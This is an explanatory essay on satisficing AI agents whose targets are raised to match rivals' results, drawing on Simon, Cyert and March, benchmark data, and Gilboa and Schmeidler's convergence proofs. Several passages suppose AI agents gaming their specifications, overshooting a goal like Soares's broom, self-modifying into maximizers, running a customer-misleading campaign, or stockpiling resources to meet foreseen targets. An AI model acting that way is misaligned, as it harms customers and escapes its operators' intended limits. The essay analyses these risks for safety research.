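# Satisficing AI agents whose targets rise with rivals' performance

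## Satisficing agents and their targets

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The social scientist Herbert Simon set out the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to describe how people and firms decide when they cannot work out every consequence of every choice. A satisficer accepts any option whose result reaches a set target, which researchers usually call the aspiration level. A maximizer always prefers the option with the best expected result.

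The idea has since moved into computer science, where an agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with some freedom in how it does so. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's idea to current AI agents, arguing that they generally cannot compute the best policy over all possible futures and have to settle for a course of action that looks adequate given their knowledge and resources. Most firms that deploy these agents have competitors, though, and can raise an agent's target when a competitor does better. It is then an open question whether the agent is still satisficing.

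### Simon's good-enough rule

Simon argued against the "economic man" of textbook theory, who can attach a pay-off to every possible outcome, rank the pay-offs and pick the best alternative. He knew of no evidence that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler pay-off function with only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. A man selling his house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory, which makes $15,000 his aspiration level. The chooser looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes all score 1, and if alternatives come one at a time, he takes the first that qualifies. Simon named this behaviour "satisficing" in 1956.

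Suppose an AI agent has to choose one of ten sales campaigns, which earn 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and the firm has set a target of 60. A satisficer may run any of the five campaigns that earn 60 or more, while a maximizer runs the one that earns 100. If the agent does not know the earnings in advance and studies the campaigns one by one in random order, a satisficer finds one that reaches the target after studying fewer than two on average. A maximizer that does not know the highest possible earnings has to study all ten. The satisficer's campaign earns 80 on average, so the firm gives up an average of 20 in earnings in exchange for the shorter search.

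Simon compared the saving with a distinction from linear programming, the branch of mathematics that plans the use of limited resources. Checking whether a plan is feasible is a separate computation from finding the best plan. A required pay-off is just one more condition for a feasible plan to meet, so once a plan meets it, nobody needs to know whether a better one exists. He tried something similar on chess, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10^24 variations, and found that he could settle two middle-game positions by looking at fewer than 100 lines of play in each. His argument depends heavily on the proviso that the chooser can set the minimum pay-off "reasonably".

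Simon also answered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Offers for a house often arrive in sequence, so the seller must accept or refuse $16,000 before he learns whether $25,000 is coming. And if each extra dollar is worth much less to him than the one before, scoring offers as 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory) is a tolerable approximation to a finer scale. These are good answers for the house, but they don't help much with an agent that can see all ten campaigns and their earnings at once. Such an agent needs a different reason to stop at 60.

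### Three formal versions

Simon's description can be read mathematically in more than one way, and the readings in current use differ when results are uncertain. Here, X is the result of an option, E[X] is its expected value (the average of all possible results, weighted by probability), and T is the target.

The most literal reading of satisficing is a stopping rule, in which the agent examines options in some order and takes the first one with E[X] ≥ T. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives essentially this as the standard definition for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent picks at random until it finds an option whose average reward is above its aspiration level, then sticks with that option. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong (2011), uses the same test on expected value. Its example is a satisficer that makes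 paperclips and has a target of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A pass/fail score follows Simon's 1 and 0 more literally. The agent scores 1 if X ≥ T and 0 otherwise, and picks the option with the highest expected score. That expected score equals P(X ≥ T), so the agent maximizes its chance of reaching the target. *General agents contain world models* (2025) likewise defines an optimal goal-conditioned agent, meaning one that takes a goal as its input, as one whose policy maximizes the probability of achieving the goal. A more realistic "bounded" agent in the same paper only has to come within a set failure rate of that optimum, for goals up to a certain complexity. An agent with a pass/fail score is still a maximizer in the strict sense, but it maximizes the probability of earning enough rather than the amount it earns.

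Under an exact target, the agent chooses so that E[X] = T, and it may randomize between options to do so. With a target of 60, it can run the one of the ten campaigns that earns 60, or toss a fair coin between the ones that earn 20 and 100, since 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) covers a broader form, in which the expected totals of several measures must together fall within a set of acceptable values.

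When the earnings of the ten campaigns are certain, the stop rule and the pass/fail score accept the same five. The next example has four campaigns with uncertain earnings, which the agent examines in alphabetical order with the target still at 60.

| Campaign | Possible earnings | Expected earnings | Chance of reaching 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 or 100, equally likely | 70 | 50% |
| B | 65 for certain | 65 | 100% |
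| C | 20 or 100, equally likely | 60 | 50% |
| D | 100 with a 90% chance, otherwise 0 | 90 | 90% |

An agent with the stop rule takes A, because it considers A first and A's expected earnings of 70 exceed the target. An agent with the pass/fail score takes B, the only campaign certain to meet the target. An agent with the exact target takes C, because every other campaign, and every mixture that includes one, averages more than 60. A plain maximizer takes D.

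Commenters on Armstrong's post ran into the same problem. One compared 20 paperclips for certain with a gamble that had a 90% chance of an astronomically large number and a 10% chance of none, and assumed that a satisficer would take the 20. An agent with a pass/fail score would. Another replied that both options meet the threshold in expectation, so an agent with the stop rule could just as well take the gamble. A third raised a worse case, a one in 10^100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips. Its expected value is 10, which exceeds a target of 9, although the agent will almost certainly get nothing. Armstrong eventually judged the disagreement to be about words. He was probably right about the word "satisficer", but anyone building such an agent must pick one of the rules, and that choice will affect how the agent behaves.

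### Why safety researchers proposed limited targets

Satisficers interest AI safety researchers because of what maximizers do with faulty instructions. Dima and colleagues start from specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. Suppose the campaign that earns 100 does so by misleading customers, and the earnings figure does not record this. A maximizer would run that campaign, while a satisficer with a target of 60 could instead choose any of four others.

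That slack is the main appeal of satisficing. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that fulfil constraints instead of maximizing an objective, points out that usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, maximizes a given function, while many policies meet a constraint. The designer can use this freedom to favour cautious behaviour, such as actions that change little in the environment. With five acceptable campaigns, a firm can add a second test, such as which draws the fewest complaints, and still reach its target of 60.

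How much protection a target gives depends on the version of satisficing, and a pass/fail score gives little. Nate Soares explains why in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a 2017 talk he gave as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He uses the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose Mickey writes a program for the broom, with a score that depends on whether the cauldron is full. Extra buckets earn nothing, so the goal looks modest. But the program maximizes the expected score, which puts no limit on the broom's effort. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it can gain a little by fetching more water, in case there is a leak or the brim is higher than it seemed.

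The stop rule does not have this defect, since the agent stops once it finds an acceptable option. But both the stop rule and the pass/fail score permit overshooting, because under either one a campaign that earns 100 is as good as one that earns 60. SatisfIA distinguishes its approach from satisficing because an agent that only needs to reach *at least* the target can still maximize. Armstrong argues that a self-modifying satisficer may find that the easiest way to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximizer. An exact target rules out overshooting, but only on average. SatisfIA warns of an agent that is told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature and randomizes between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. A target of 60 therefore allows a milder campaign than the one that earns 100, but the designer has to add the preference for mildness separately.

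### The agent and its operator

In the house sale, the seller alone names the price, hears the offers and changes the price as he goes. Simon thought that the aspiration level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find, so a chooser who finds nothing acceptable lowers it until something is.

An AI agent pursues a target set by its operator, the person or firm that deploys it. Dima and colleagues treat the aspiration as an instruction from a user to the agent, and in Soares's story Mickey writes the score that the broom pursues. Soares stresses that the fault lies in what Mickey wrote, since the broom does not rebel but carries out his program too effectively.

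Because of this split, a satisficing agent may have an operator who does not satisfice. The agent can apply the stop rule correctly every month while the operator looks at the earnings and sets the target as high as possible. The agent's conduct can therefore change without any change to its code.

In an appendix, Simon showed that a target can itself be chosen by optimization. His example is a house seller who knows the probability of every offer on every future day. The seller's best acceptance price for today is the price he can expect if he doesn't sell today and sets his later prices the same way. Suppose each day's best offer is equally likely to be 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and he must take whatever comes on the last day. He can then expect 55 on the last day, so he should refuse anything lower the day before. Half of that day's offers are above 55, and these average 80, so with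 two days left he can expect 67.5, which is his acceptance price one day earlier. Each day he accepts any offer that meets his price, as a satisficer would, but because he chose those prices by optimization, no other way of selling has a higher expected price. Simon doubted that real sellers know nearly enough to do this. He expected them to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust until they get one they accept.

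Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that repeatedly picks among options with unknown average rewards and learns from the results. They define an "optimal" satisfaction level, halfway between the expected rewards of the best and second-best options. At that level only the best option is acceptable, so satisficing is equivalent to optimizing. For the ten campaigns, the level is 95. An operator would need to know the two highest expected rewards to set a target there directly, and operators seldom do. But a competitor's results roughly indicate what is attainable, so an operator who keeps matching them may reach that level without calculating it.

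The claim under test is that a satisficer ends up behaving like a maximizer if its target rises with its rivals' results. Each time a rival does better, the operator raises the target and fewer options are acceptable, until only the best option available to the agent is left.

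## Targets defined by rivals' results

How much an agent's target rises when a rival improves depends on the operator's rule for calculating the target. Researchers have studied such rules since the 1960s, but for firms and managers rather than AI agents. Most start from a formula in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) by Richard Cyert and James March, who, like Simon, belonged to the Carnegie school of organisation research.

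### The Cyert and March formula

Cyert and March proposed that an organisation forms its next target from its old target, its own last result and the last results of comparable organisations. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, write this as:

A(t) = a₁ × A(t−1) + a₂ × P(t−1) + a₃ × C(t−1), where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

An agent can set each period's target as a weighted sum of its previous target, its own previous result and its competitors' previous average result. Suppose an agent had a target of 60 and earned 70, while its competitors averaged 80. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its next target is 30 + 21 + 16 = 67. Luo and Shinkle (2024) describe target-setting with the same three reference points and a weight on each.

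If a₃ is zero, the formula gives an own-history target, computed from the agent's past results. If a₃ is 1 and the other weights are zero, it gives a pure rival-set target, which depends only on competitors' results. Intermediate weights give a mixture of the two. An own-history target can never exceed the agent's best past result unless the operator started it higher, whereas a rival-set target can exceed it if competitors do better.

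An own-history target can rise without competitors because the agent may overshoot it. An agent that applies the stop rule to the ten sales campaigns with a target of 60 may happen to pick the one that earns 80. If the operator makes that result the next target, the agent then has to earn 80, 90 or 100. The target never falls, because the agent never earns less than its target, and it will eventually reach 100 if the agent examines the campaigns in a new random order each month. An agent with an exact target would earn 60 every month, so its target would stay at 60. A rival-set target can rise even when the agent does exactly what it did last month.

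If the agent keeps earning 70 and its competitors keep averaging 80, the target settles at (0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 80) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 74, and the agent then misses it by 4 every time. The weight on the old target affects how quickly the target reaches this level, but not the level itself.

Philip Bromiley proposed a variant in 1991 that switches between the two kinds of target. A firm below the industry average aims for that average, and a firm at or above it aims for 1.05 times its own last result. The reasoning is that a leading firm would not be content to slip back towards the average. An agent under this rule still faces rising targets after it overtakes its competitors, since each success raises the next target by 5%. If it kept succeeding, its target would double in a little over 14 periods.

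### Averages, quartiles and first place

An operator that wants to follow its rivals also has to choose which ones. Suppose five rivals score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and then the best improves to 100 while the other scores stay the same. The table compares five rules, and its last two columns show how many of the ten campaigns still meet the target.

| Rule | Target before | Target after | Campaigns that qualify before | Campaigns that qualify after |
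|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' average | 70 | 72 | 4 | 3 |
| Rivals' upper quartile | 80 | 80 | 3 | 3 |
| Best rival | 90 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Best rival plus 5% | 94.5 | 105 | 1 | 0 |
| Finish first | above 90 | above 100 | 1 | 0 |

The average spreads one rival's gain over the whole group, so an improvement of 10 raises it by 2, and with fifty rivals it would rise by only 0.2. The upper quartile, here the second-highest of the five scores, does not change when the leader improves, but it can rise when the middle of the field catches up. If the rival on 70 improves to 85 instead, the upper quartile rises from 80 to 85, the average rises to 73 and the best score stays at 90. A target equal to the best score rises by the leader's full 10, and a target 5% above the best score rises by 10.5. Two firms that each set a target 5% above the other's score can push each other's targets up indefinitely.

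The rule of finishing first differs from the other four because nobody knows the required score until the period is over. The figures in the table assume that the rivals repeat their last results. If their results might change, an agent cannot be sure that any particular score is enough, and a slightly higher score always improves its chances. This rule matters most when a client renews only its best supplier's contract.

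When every rival improves by 10, the average, the upper quartile and the best score all rise by 10. The choice among these three affects how high the target is and how much a single outlier can move it, but not how fast it rises when all rivals improve equally. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (2025) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model of how firms search for improvements, and includes the spillover of one firm's gains onto others.

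A meta-analysis of 99 studies, summarised on the Beedie School of Business page *Daniela Blettner*, found that organisations respond differently to comparison with relevant peers than to comparison with the highest performers, especially when they are already above their targets. A satisficer that has reached its target and could stop is in the same position.

### Lag, smoothing and the one-way rule

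Operators rarely have this month's figures for their rivals. This lag lowers the target by a fixed amount but does not slow its rise. If the best rival gains 2 points a month and the operator works from figures that are three months old, the target is 6 points below the rival's current score but still rises by 2 points a month.

Smoothing moves the target only part of the way towards the new figure, and a₁ controls this in the Cyert and March formula. Suppose the target is 90, the best rival's score jumps from 90 to 100, and the operator puts a weight of 0.8 on the old target and 0.2 on the rival's score. The target rises to 92, then 93.6, then 94.9, covering about half the distance in three periods. With equal weights it would reach 95 in one. The organisation theorist Henrich Greve (2002) makes the same distinction for targets based on an organisation's own past results, with managers who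 concentrate on current performance adjusting their targets faster than those who look further back.

Smoothing softens a sudden jump, but against steady progress it works much like a lag. If the rival gains 2 points every month, a smoothed target with a weight of 0.8 on its previous value ends up 10 points behind the rival and rises at the same rate. Gradual adjustment therefore delays the rise in the agent's target but does not protect the agent from it.

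Under a one-way rule, the operator can raise the target but never lower it. The plain formula can lower it. If the old target is 67, the agent scores 50 and its rivals average 55, the weights used above give a new target of 59.5, but a one-way rule would keep it at 67. Repeatedly raising a target under such a rule is a target ratchet, and the target follows the highest score that rivals have ever reached, regardless of their current scores.

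A target that can rise but never fall is sensitive to luck. Suppose a single rival scores 80, 90 or 100 each month with equal probability and never improves. A target equal to its last score averages 90. A one-way target reaches 100 the first time the rival does and stays there, and the chance of this happening within six months is about 91%. Smoothing does help here. If the rival scores 100 once and then returns to 90, a one-way target that started at 90 ends at 92 if the operator smooths the scores with a weight of 0.8 on the previous average, and at 100 without smoothing.

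### How organisations set their targets

Few researchers have seen the actual targets of the firms they study, so most estimate them from past results and industry averages, then check whether the estimates explain what the firms did next. Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, used real planning figures from the branches of a large bank. A branch's new target was higher if its old target was higher and if its last result had beaten that target. The gap between a branch's result and the results of comparable units had a negative effect, so of two branches with the same old target and the same result, the one that trailed its peers would tend to get the higher new target. According to Sinha and colleagues, the old target had the largest influence of the three.

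The bank's targets did lean towards peers' results, but the peers were branches of the same bank under the same management, which is quite different from a firm reacting to a competitor. The same reservation applies to a study, described by IESE Business School, of 376 similar branches of a travel retailer in 18 regions over five years. In the study's account, managers can use peer results to tell a temporary gain from a lasting one before they revise a target. If one branch's sales jump and similar branches' sales do not, a manager has some reason to leave the target alone, so comparison with peers can restrain a ratchet.

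Evidence on separate firms is less direct. Greve (2003) tried many combinations of weights and found that 0.8 on the industry average and 0.2 on the firm's own history best fitted the firms' behaviour. Harris and Bromiley (2007) also found that comparison with the industry dominated. But neither study used targets taken from the firms' plans. *Rationalizing Organizational Change* suggests more generally that earlier studies may have detected target-based decisions where there were none, because they did not test that explanation against others such as rational choice.

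Studies that use actual targets, or close stand-ins, have mixed results. Washburn and Bromiley (2012) used planning data from a carmaker and found that the main influences on its targets depended on whether it had met its previous targets. Blettner and colleagues (2015) and Hu and colleagues (2017) studied magazine publishers and used the number of copies printed as a stand-in for the target, which executives at a few of the companies confirmed was fair. Blettner and colleagues examined how attention shifts from a magazine's own record to its competitors over its life cycle, and Hu and colleagues examined the conditions under which firms make that shift.

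Sinha and colleagues ran their own test with MBA students, who played a business simulation in teams of three to five. Each team managed a battery manufacturer for up to eight simulated years and set its own sales targets. A higher target unlocked a larger research budget, but a team that repeatedly missed its targets went bankrupt. The researchers compared four models using data from 336 simulated firms over 1,457 firm-years. The model that treats a firm's own record and its industry as two separate targets fit best. In that model, the industry target had a strong effect (a coefficient of 0.84), while the firm's own record had no significant effect.

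This is much weaker evidence for rival-set targets than it looks, because of how the researchers measured the industry target. The teams played against the simulation, not each other, so they had no rivals' sales to look at. The researchers built the industry target by multiplying each firm's own past sales by the growth of the market, so a team that planned to grow with the market would score highly on that measure. When they fitted the original Cyert and March formula, which includes the firm's own sales as a separate term, the industry term had no significant effect. The weights also added up to 0.78 instead of 1, and teams tended to lower their targets over time. They probably did so because they were penalized for missing targets, which suggests that one-way rules are less likely where the people who set targets are also penalized for missing them. The operator of an AI agent may face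 a much smaller penalty for a missed target than those teams did.

The field evidence supports the modest claim that organisations' targets often move towards their peers' results. Most of these researchers measured peer performance by an industry average, which moves little when one firm pulls ahead. Their results therefore can't show that firms commonly tie their targets to the best competitor's results, the rule under which a single rival has the most influence on a satisficer.

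### Targets pegged to the best AI model

A target based on rivals' results also requires those results to be visible. Sinha and colleagues point out that rivals' results are hard to see in industries with many privately held firms and easy to see in banking, where regulators require disclosure. AI is closer to banking in this respect, since developers and independent testers publish benchmark scores for most new models.

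Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026 it published figures on how long each model had led the index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days. An operator that tied its agent's target to the top score and updated it immediately would have kept it unchanged for almost a year, then raised it about seven times a year.

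Each of those rises would have been small. The top score has climbed by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, or roughly two points per change of leader. The index cannot measure individual models that precisely. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026, scored 157.9, with a confidence interval from 155.4 to 165.5. GPT-5.5 Pro, released 49 days later, scored 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3. The two intervals mostly overlap. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also recalculates the index from time to time, which can shift old scores slightly. A one-way rule would turn some of this measurement error into permanent increases in the target.

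If the target were reviewed quarterly, it would change less often. A typical quarter would have two new leaders but only one rise in the target, of about 3.5 points. The total rise over the year would be the same.

The choice of index also matters, because indexes weigh abilities differently and may disagree about which model leads. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65. Neither index measures what a firm earns from its agents, and a better model does not necessarily run a better sales campaign. The seven-week figure is therefore most relevant to an operator that promises its customers performance equal to the best available model. An operator that compares earnings has a target that changes only as often as its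 competitors' earnings do.

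## Why a rising target makes a satisficer act like a maximizer

The argument has four premises:

1. The operator bases the agent's target on what rivals achieve.
2. Rivals keep improving.
3. Each rise in the target removes some of the options the agent would have accepted.
4. The last option left is the best one available to the agent.

If all four premises hold, the agent ends up making the same choices as a maximizer, although its code still contains a stop rule. Organisations' targets tend to move towards their peers' results, which gives some support to the first premise. The other three hold only under conditions that this short version leaves out.

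### Ten campaigns and a rising target

The satisficer from the earlier example studies the ten sales campaigns in random order. The operator starts with a target of 60 and raises it by 10 each time the best rival gains 10.

| Target | Campaigns that qualify | Average earnings | Average number studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 80 | 1.8 |
| 70 | 4 | 85 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3 | 90 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 2 | 95 | 3.7 |
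| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.5 |
| 110 | 0 | – | 10, without success |

Each rise in the target cuts the satisficer's average shortfall against a maximizer by 5, from 20 at the first target to zero at 100. Even at 100, the satisficer usually searches less than a maximizer that does not know the highest possible earnings, because the satisficer can stop as soon as it finds the campaign that earns 100. At 110 no campaign qualifies, and the agent's behaviour depends on what its designer told it to do in that case.

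For a fixed list of options, raising the target can never add an acceptable option, because every option that meets the higher target also meets the lower one. But a rise does not always remove an option. For example, raising the target from 61 to 70 leaves the same four campaigns acceptable.

The list of campaigns may change, though. Suppose a better AI model comes out and every firm adopts it, so that each of the agent's campaigns earns 10 more. The rival's earnings rise from 60 to 70, the target rises with them, and five campaigns still qualify. The argument therefore holds only if rivals improve faster than the agent's own options do. Firms that rent their models from the same few developers may often improve together, in which case a rising target does not reduce the agent's slack.

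The last premise depends on where the target stops. Only a target above 90 and no higher than 100 singles out the best campaign. If rivals stall at 80, three campaigns remain acceptable. If the best rival jumps from 90 to 110, the agent goes from two acceptable campaigns to none. A target that rises by 10 or less at a time cannot skip the gap between the best and second-best campaigns. But with a hundred campaigns that earn 1, 2, 3, up to 100, the gap would be only 1 wide and much easier to skip.

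A high target also removes most of the difference between the three versions of satisficing. In the earlier example of four campaigns with uncertain earnings, the three versions made three different choices at a target of 60. At a target of 90, all three choose D, the maximizer's choice, because it is the only campaign with expected earnings of 90 and also the one most likely to earn that much. The pass/fail agent switches to D at a target of only 66. At 60 it chose campaign B, which earns 65 for certain, whereas D earns nothing one time in ten.

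The last rise in the target, from 90 to 100, matters most for safety. Suppose, as before, that the campaign that earns 100 does so by misleading customers, and that the designer has told the agent to pick the acceptable campaign that draws the fewest complaints. At a target of 90, the agent can still run the honest campaign that earns 90. At 100, only the misleading campaign is acceptable, so the instruction to minimize complaints no longer affects the agent's choice.

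### What Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

So far, the agent could learn what a campaign earns by studying it. Many agents can learn only by trying an option and seeing the result, so a lucky or unlucky start can mislead them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) prove in *Case-Based Optimization* that such a satisficer can still end up choosing the best options almost all the time if its target moves in a particular way.

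Their decision maker chooses one option per period and remembers the results. It gives each option a score:

score = (number of times chosen) × (average result − target)

The decision maker always picks the option with the highest score, and an option it has never tried scores zero. An option that beats the target gets a positive score that grows with use, so the decision maker keeps choosing it. An option that falls short gets a lower score each time, until an untried option scores higher. The learner in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* uses the same scoring formula with a fixed target.

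In most periods, the target moves part of the way towards the best average result so far:

new target = α × old target + (1 − α) × best average so far

Here α is between 0 and 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this rule "realistic" because it lowers a target that the decision maker keeps missing and raises one that the decision maker beats easily.

Realism alone does not make the agent act like a maximizer. Suppose its target starts at 50, α is 0.5, and the first campaign it tries earns 60 every time. The target rises to 55, 57.5, then 58.75, approaching 60 but never passing it. The campaign's score stays positive, so the agent never tries another, although four of the other nine earn more.

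Gilboa and Schmeidler's remedy is to make the target "ambitious" as well. In certain periods the target jumps to a fixed amount above the best average so far, whatever its previous value. If that amount is 5, the target in the example jumps from just under 60 to 65. The familiar campaign now has a negative score and the untried ones still score zero, so the agent tries one of those. Suppose that campaign earns 40. The target falls back towards 60 but stays slightly above it, so the agent keeps trying new campaigns until one beats the target. If that one earns 80, the target rises towards 80 and the agent stays with that campaign until the next jump, to 85. Enough jumps lead the agent to the campaign that earns 100. Later jumps, to 105, cause only short detours, because the target falls back towards 100 and the agent returns to its best campaign.

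Theorem 2 of the paper extends this to options with random results. It requires:

- a finite number of options;
- results that are independent draws from a fixed distribution for each option, with a finite average and variance;
- pushes that never end, but become so rare that their share of all periods tends to zero.

Under these conditions, whatever the initial target, the share of choices that go to options with the highest expected result tends to 1 with probability 1. Theorem 1 uses a high initial target instead of the pushes, so the decision maker tries every option before the target falls. It is weaker because how high the target must start depends on the options' results, which the decision maker does not know in advance.

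The averaging rule matters just as much as the pushes. If the target stayed at 1,000 forever, all ten campaigns would fall short by between 900 and 990. Under the scoring rule, the agent chooses each campaign with a frequency inversely proportional to its shortfall, so the best campaign would get about 10.5% of the choices and the worst about 9.5%, which is close to choosing at random. A target that is only slightly too high does less damage. At a constant 110, the best campaign gets about 34% of the choices and the worst about 3%, but the agent still runs another campaign about two-thirds of the time.

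### Does a rival-set target meet the conditions?

A rival's improvement can serve as a push to the agent's target. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the timing and size of the pushes can depend on past events, as long as the size neither shrinks towards zero nor becomes too large. A rival that overtakes the agent's best average by a clear margin would qualify.

The target must also keep rising, and rivals don't guarantee that it will. If every rival stalls at 80, an agent that has found a campaign earning 80 will keep it, because its target will never rise again. An operator who relies on rivals to push the agent to the best option therefore needs at least one of them to come close to that option.

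Steadily improving rivals violate the opposite condition, that pushes become rare. For example, a target tied to the top score on Epoch AI's index would push the agent at a roughly constant rate, so the agent would keep spending part of its time on inferior options. This failure is mild, since the agent could still choose its best option most of the time.

A more serious problem is that a target set only by rivals' results need not come back down. In the theorem, the target returns to the agent's own best average after each push, which lets the agent settle. A target equal to the best rival's result stays at the rival's level, and under a one-way rule it doesn't fall even if the rival's result does. If the agent can't reach that level, it is in the same position as the agent with the permanent target of 110. The Cyert and March formula takes the agent's own last result into account, but it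 also keeps pulling the target towards rivals' results, so an agent that trails its rivals keeps missing its target.

Competition can also violate the assumption that each option's results come from a fixed distribution. If two firms sell to the same customers, a rival's better campaign may reduce what the agent's own campaigns earn. The agent's records are then out of date, and its earnings fall just as its target rises.

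An agent that writes its own campaigns also has no fixed, finite list of options. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that with infinitely many unrelated options, their decision maker would keep trying new ones forever. They expect a similar result if neighbouring options perform alike, as prices of $20 and $20.01 would, but they do not prove it.

A target set by rivals' performance is therefore ambitious in the sense of Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, but not realistic. The theorem best fits an operator that raises the target when a rival pulls ahead, then lets it gradually return to what the agent can achieve. This policy is gentler than the target ratchet, and under the theorem's conditions it leads to the best option more reliably.

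### Three senses of "like a maximizer"

Saying that an agent acts like a maximizer can mean that it makes the same choice as a maximizer now, that it makes the same choices in the long run, or that it seeks resources to the same extent.

The agent makes the same choice as a maximizer if its target lies between its best and second-best options when it chooses. Between rises, it still stops once it meets its target. At a target of 80 it is indifferent between three campaigns, and a designer can still steer it towards the mildest. But the designer has less room to do this as the target approaches the agent's best option. If the target rises by 10 each month from 60, the agent earns an average of 20, 15, 10, 5 and then 0 less than its best option would bring in, whereas with a fixed target of 60 it would earn 20 less every month. Slow rises therefore delay the shift to maximizing, and the delay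 is longer if the agent's best option is far above its rivals' results.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that their agent makes the same choices as a maximizer in the long run, but this allows any number of early mistakes. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* makes a stronger claim for a more favourable case. It measures regret, the total reward an agent can expect to lose by not always choosing the best option. Without any information about the rewards, regret grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. The paper argues that with a target halfway between the best and second-best options, regret stays below a finite bound however long the agent runs. The proof relies on an approximation, which simulations in the paper support. A rival whose result happened to fall between those two options would unintentionally give the agent useful information.

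Of the ways a satisficer might act like a maximizer, seeking more resources worries safety researchers most. A maximizer can use more money, computing power or customer data whenever these would improve its result. An agent that follows the stop rule and can already reach its fixed target of 60 has no such use for them, though an agent with a pass/fail score might, like the broom in Soares's story. The question is whether a rising target gives the stop-rule agent a reason to acquire more than it needs today.

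A rising target makes a satisficer act like a maximizer if the agent can foresee the rises and has to keep meeting its target for many months. Suppose the target is 60 this month and rises by 10 every month, and the agent can save any surplus to cover a later shortfall. If it saves nothing, it can meet its target for at most five months, because its best campaign earns 100 a month. If it runs that campaign from the start, it saves 40, 30, 20 and 10 in the first four months, which is enough to cover its shortfalls through the ninth month. It therefore has a reason to choose the best campaign in the first month, even though half the campaigns would meet that month's target. After the ninth month it needs more than its campaigns can earn, so a bigger budget or a larger customer list would be useful from the beginning.

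The claim that a rising target makes a satisficer act like a maximizer is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental finding. The decision maker in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model chooses what looks best in the short run and has nothing to save. The inference also requires that the agent's task extend over many target reviews, that the agent know or guess that the target will rise, and that it be able to carry something over from one period to the next. An agent that starts afresh every month, with only that month's target, has no reason to stockpile. But if the agent's own results raise its future targets, it has a reason to hold back.

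### Simulated agents that compare themselves with others

Comparing rewards with a target was known to help simple learning programs before current AI agents appeared. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) trained simulated learners to find food in a small grid with walls. One kind of learner received a reward of 1 at the food and 0 at almost every other square. Another received the same reward minus an aspiration level. Over 2,500 steps in a 7 by 7 grid, the learner with the aspiration level collected an average of about 2,097 in rewards, and the ordinary learner about 1,322. Subtracting the aspiration level made the reward negative at every square without food, so the learner avoided squares it had already visited and reached the food sooner.

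The learner did worse when the aspiration level was too high or too low, and the researchers found the right level by trying many values. They mention that an agent might learn the level from its peers, but in the simulations the designer supplied it. The learner was a maximizer from the start, because subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which long-run plan is best. The aspiration level only changed how it explored. The study is evidence that a well-chosen target speeds up learning, but it does little to establish whether a rising target changes what a satisficer wants to reach.

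Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo (2025) come much closer to the question in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, which simulates populations of 100 agents, each looking for a good strategy. A strategy is a series of yes/no decisions that interact, so changing one can make others better or worse. An agent can change only one decision at a time, but it can see what the change would achieve before making it. In their main example, an agent is satisfied if it is in the top 25% of the population and refuses any change that would put it in the bottom 25%. In between, it makes changes at random, whether or not they improve its performance, until it reaches the top 25%.

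At the start, a quarter of the agents are satisfied and stop searching. The others continue, some overtake them, and the result needed for a place in the top 25% rises. Within about ten periods it is close to the best possible. Eventually only the highest few results satisfy the agents, and many agents reach them, even though none ever aimed to do better than three-quarters of the population. Of the work on aspiration levels considered here, this matches the four premises most closely, because the target follows the others' results, the others improve, and the set of acceptable strategies shrinks until it contains only the best.

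But many agents do not get there. As the others improve, the bottom 25% also rises, and an agent that can only reach a better strategy by way of a worse one eventually refuses every available change and remains unsatisfied. Zeijen and colleagues illustrate this with Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, which added a clickable screen and an app store when the iPhone and Android phones overtook it but was unwilling to give up its keyboard. This is their interpretation of one company's history, not a test of the model.

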